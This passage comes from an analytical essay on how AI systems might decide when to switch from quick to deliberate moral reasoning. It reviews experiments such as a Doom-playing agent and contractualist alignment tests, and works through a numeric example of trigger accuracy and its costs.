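- At least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same.
- The player reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds.

Before playing the full game, Bailo tested the first trigger on 600 questions about which command to give, counting an answer as correct if it matched a set of hand-written rules. Five fast models had similar accuracy, between 54% and 60%. But the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one varied from 60% to 89%. Confidence was least informative in the two most accurate models, where this figure was not much above the 50% expected by chance.

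The usefulness of the switch depended on how informative the model's confidence was. When the model with the most informative confidence passed its least confident 30% of decisions to the reasoning model, accuracy rose from 56% to 75%, compared with about 60% when it passed on a random 30%. The gain over random choice fell by half when Bailo shuffled the answer options. There was no gain for the two most accurate models.

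Even the 89% is less impressive than it looks. That model was confident about fights and doors, which it handled well, and unsure about exits and items, which it handled badly. Within each kind of situation, its confidence did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A chatbot with similar confidence might think longer about euthanasia questions in general, but not about the one gossip question it had got wrong.

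The 33 full games were less encouraging, as no version reached the exit. Bailo compared the reasoning model with a fixed instruction to explore, using the same triggers, and the player covered as much of the map with either. The player died about twice as often under the fixed instruction, but with three games per version this could be chance. The reasoning model, which had been told that some doors need keys, also often mistook ordinary closed doors for locked ones. Stopping at the right moment helps a system little if its longer reasoning is no better than a simple rule.

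### Deciding when a rule may be broken

Two research projects deal with moral judgment directly. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed 301 people's answers about when it is acceptable to cut in line. The 25 scenarios were set at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one, a customer who has dropped his spoon wants to get another without queueing again.

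Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees. If people had simply applied the rule against cutting, they would have rejected every case. If they had allowed cutting only by people who didn't want the main service, which at a deli is buying food, opinion on each case should have been close to unanimous.

Participants also rated how each case would affect the people in line and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. The last rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts. Awad and colleagues regard asking "What if everyone did that?" as a form of slow thinking based on what people could agree to. Another form considers outcomes. They combined the ratings in a graphical model in which a verdict can depend directly on the scenario (fast thinking) or on an evaluation of its effects (slow thinking).

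The study does not show that anyone switched from intuitive to deliberative judgment. The researchers did not limit people's time or load their working memory, and they acknowledge that more research is needed to confirm that asking what would happen if everyone did the same involves slow thinking. Asking people to evaluate the effects before giving a verdict also made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already evaluated the effects without being asked. People may instead have reached a verdict first and rated the effects to match.

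### Matching the effort to the case

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a switch for moral questions. Contractualists hold that people should act on terms that everyone affected could agree to. Real negotiation is the most faithful way to find such terms, but it is slow. An AI system could simulate the negotiation instead, or apply a rule that summarises earlier agreements, which is cheaper still. The proposal is to choose the method m with the highest expected value of

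Πᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Π means the gains are multiplied together. For two people, gains of 3 and 4 give 12, while gains of 6 and 1 give 6, although the total is 7 both times. The formula therefore favours shared benefits over the largest total.

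Suppose a rule takes 1 unit of effort and leads to the second arrangement, whose product is 6, while a simulated negotiation takes 4 units and leads to the first, whose product is 12. Subtracting the effort from the product gives 5 for the rule and 8 for the negotiation, so the negotiation is the better method. In a trivial case where the products are 0.6 for the rule and 1.2 for the negotiation, and each method takes the same effort as before, the rule is better, with a score of −0.4 against −2.8.

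These comparisons depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Halving the unit used to measure gains would double every gain and quadruple the product for two people, but leave the cost unchanged. Simulated negotiation would then look worthwhile in more cases, although the cases themselves had not changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible way to formalise their idea, and did not use it in their experiment.

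In the experiment, the switch was simply an instruction telling language models to choose between applying rules and simulating a negotiation, based on how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake. The main test had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when the collaborator is unreachable. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit from breaking a rule. In the 120 easy cases, the rule and the negotiation favoured the same answer, as in a no-conflict version of a moral dilemma.

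Models that only applied rules did well on easy cases and badly on hard ones. Models that always simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models that chose between the methods were in between in accuracy and length. Choosing helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the outcome of an ideal negotiation as their standard for the hard cases. The near-perfect score for simulated negotiation is therefore partly built in. The easy cases also offered smaller benefits, and only to the rule-breaker. A model could tell the two kinds apart by looking at the stakes, without detecting any conflict between the rule and the benefit. Even so, this is the only one of these systems whose developers report testing its switch on moral cases:

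| System | What starts slower processing | Tests on moral cases |
|---|---|---|
| SOFAI on grids | Low confidence, little experience or poor progress, if the expected gain justifies the cost | None: grid navigation |
| SOFAI with language models | Repeated failure of a correctness check | None: graph colouring and debugging |
| GPT-5 router | Type of conversation, complexity, need for tools, user's request | None in OpenAI's description of the router |
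| System Switch | Low confidence or lack of progress | None: Doom |
| Resource-rational contractualism | Unusual situation, high stakes | 240 test cases, with the researchers' own answers |

### Two quick evaluations

De Neys's argument about circularity also applies to machines. A conflict between two answers cannot trigger longer reasoning if only longer reasoning can produce the second answer. A conflict trigger therefore needs at least two evaluations that take little compute and can give different answers.

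Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to search an absent colleague's inbox for a contract that a client needs today. One quick evaluation scores how strongly the colleague's privacy counts against the search, and another scores how much the search would benefit the people involved. For illustration, let the scores be 0.8 and 0.7. Multiplying them, as in the measure of conflict for the anterior cingulate, gives 0.56, which could be enough to start longer reasoning. If the manager is just curious about the colleague's messages, the second score might be 0.1, so the product would be 0.08 and the assistant can refuse at once.

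Both scores would probably come from the same language model, so they could share its blind spots. A single confidence score would also take less computation. In Bailo's experiment, however, confidence was almost useless for some models, so developers can't assume it would work as a trigger. They could compare the two methods by using each to select the same number of cases for longer reasoning, then counting how many mistakes each caught.

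### A separate trigger for high stakes

A trigger that relies on conflict between quick evaluations misses cases in which all of them are confidently wrong in the same direction. For example, a landlord might ask a chatbot for a polite letter telling a tenant to leave within a week. If one evaluation checks for rules against writing letters and the other checks whether the letter would help the landlord, both will favor writing it. Neither accounts for the tenant, who may have a legal right to stay and nowhere else to go.

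Making the conflict trigger more sensitive would not help, because the two evaluations agree. The chatbot needs a separate trigger that responds to what someone could lose, in this case a home, even when nothing seems to count against the request. Booch and colleagues included high stakes among their reasons to switch, and Levine and colleagues included high stakes in their prompt.

But judging the stakes is also a quick evaluation, and a model that has overlooked the tenant may overlook the stakes as well. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model check every request against a crude list of serious consequences, such as losing a home, a job or one's liberty. This would cause many false alarms, for example when someone asks for help with a novel about an eviction. A landlord could also hide the stakes by asking for "a note about moving dates". The list would still help with honest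 requests where the model had just missed something.

### What the slow mode should do

The human evidence gives little reason to make the slow mode a calculation of costs and benefits, though a developer who believed the corrective model might do so. People often reach utilitarian answers without deliberating, and making them deliberate hardly changes the average verdict. In the proposals by Awad and by Levine, slow thinking includes asking what people could agree to.

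A utilitarian slow mode would also make the verdict depend on whether the system switched modes. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request when it answers quickly but approves the same request when it calculates consequences. A user could get approval by adding enough complications to trigger the calculation, even though those complications might have no bearing on whether the request was acceptable.

A defender of the utilitarian mode could raise the serious objection that "think harder" is an empty instruction without some standard for a better answer. But a developer can ask for certain kinds of work without specifying how to weigh the results. The slow mode could look for people the quick answer overlooked, check uncertain facts and find the strongest reason on each side. These tasks aren't morally neutral, since someone has to decide who counts as affected, but they leave room for either verdict.

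### Reconsidering the first answer

People can deliberate to justify the answer they started with, and a language model that is given its own quick answer may do something similar. SOFAI with language models makes this easy to study because its designers tried three ways of handing over a problem: the reasoning model received the problem alone, the problem with the best earlier attempt, or the full history of attempts and feedback. For graph colouring or debugging, earlier attempts come with a list of their errors. For a moral question, the reasoning model might receive only a confident verdict, and could easily end up justifying it.

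Withholding the quick verdict would keep it from directly influencing the deliberation, but if the same network produces both answers, the second may still be biased the same way. Withholding everything would also discard the information that triggered the switch. A compromise would be to pass on the competing considerations, such as the colleague's privacy and the client's deadline, but not the verdict.

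Developers can test for this kind of defence by giving the slow mode a randomly chosen first verdict. If telling it that the assistant's first answer was "yes" makes a final "yes" more likely, and telling it that the first answer was "no" makes a final "yes" less likely, the first verdict is influencing the final answer even though it carries no information.

### When to stop

A system that reasoned until its uncertainty fell below a fixed threshold might never stop. SOFAI with language models stops after a set number of attempts or when its score stops improving, but answers to moral questions have no such score. A moral version could stop when several further considerations did not change its verdict, or when it reached a limit on time or length.

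If the considerations are still balanced when the system reaches its limit for deliberation, it could say so or refer the decision to a person. But not deciding can also do harm. If two patients need the only ventilator, a system that keeps referring the decision back to the doctors may leave both without it. A developer would have to choose a default for urgent cases, which is itself a moral decision.

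The limit should also depend on how fast the situation is changing. In most versions of Bailo's Doom player, the picture the reasoning model had started from was typically between 9 and 29 seconds old by the time its plan took effect. That delay is probably acceptable for a chatbot discussing a user's will, but it may be too long for a robot helping someone who has collapsed.

### Testing the switch on no-conflict versions

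A switch that fires on the footbridge case might be responding to the conflict, or just to the word "trolley". A developer can check by also testing the no-conflict version, where pushing would kill five people to save one. If the switch fires on 70% of ordinary dilemmas and 65% of the no-conflict versions, it is mostly responding to the topic. If it fires on only 10% of the no-conflict versions, it is probably responding to the conflict, or at least to the numbers that create it.

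A request to kill five people deserves attention whatever the reason for it, and the stakes trigger should flag it. The developer should therefore test the two triggers separately and expect the no-conflict version to set off only the stakes trigger.

The pairs also become less useful if developers train on them. A system could learn to recognise the format of a trolley story without getting better at handling requests about inboxes or tenants. The test pairs should include everyday cases in which a quick refusal or approval is plainly right.

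### A worked example

How useful a switch is depends on how often it fires correctly and on what longer reasoning does afterwards. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 moral questions, of which 50 need more thought. Its trigger catches 70% of those and also fires on 10% of the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

- It catches 35 of the questions that need thought and misses 15.
- It fires on 95 of the 950 questions that do not.

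The chatbot therefore reasons at length about 130 questions, and only 27% of them needed it. This would be acceptable if reasoning were cheap and never did any harm. But longer reasoning can also talk a model out of a good answer. The table shows the number of answers improved minus the number made worse, for different rates of each:

| Share of the 35 caught questions improved | None of the 95 made worse | 5% made worse | 10% made worse |
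|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +21 | +16.25 | +11.5 |
| 20% | +7 | +2.25 | −2.5 |
| 10% | +3.5 | −1.25 | −6 |

With the same trigger, the chatbot could end up 21 answers better off or 6 worse off. The evidence from people and models doesn't show which row or column is realistic, partly because it is often unclear what counts as improving a moral answer. A developer could start with changes that nearly everyone would accept as improvements, such as correcting a wrong fact or noticing a person the quick answer overlooked.

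Reasoning at length about every question would be worse than using the switch if the reasoning did any appreciable harm. If it improved 60% of the difficult answers and made 5% of the others worse, it would improve 30 answers and spoil 47.5. If it did no harm, it would improve 30 answers instead of the switch's 21, but the chatbot would have to reason about 1,000 questions instead of 130.

A more sensitive trigger isn't necessarily better either. One that caught 90% of the questions that need thought but fired on 30% of the others would produce 45 correct alarms and 285 false ones. At the same rates of improvement and harm, the net gain would be 12.75 answers, compared with 16.25 for the original trigger.

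The trigger's benefit also depends heavily on the share of difficult questions. If only 10 of the 1,000 needed thought, the original trigger would catch 7 and fire on 99 others, for a net loss of 0.75 answers. If 500 needed thought, it would catch 350 and fire on only 50 others, for a net gain of 207.5. Half of Levine and colleagues' test cases were hard, so a switch that does well on them could still do badly where hard cases are rare.

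Counting answers also gives every mistake equal weight. The 15 missed questions may include the tenant's eviction, where all the quick evaluations agreed. Suppose a stakes trigger catches 6 of the 15 but adds 40 false alarms. The net gain rises only from 16.25 to 17.85 answers, but the extra trigger could easily be worthwhile if those 6 questions involved people losing their homes.

In a real system, nobody would know that the trigger had missed 15 questions, because their answers would look like the other 855 quick answers. Developers could send a random sample of quick answers to longer reasoning, or to human reviewers, to look for mistakes. But a 1% sample would include only about one missed question for every 6,700 moral questions the chatbot received. A developer with millions of users could still learn a lot this way, but a hospital testing its own system would need to check a much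 larger share.
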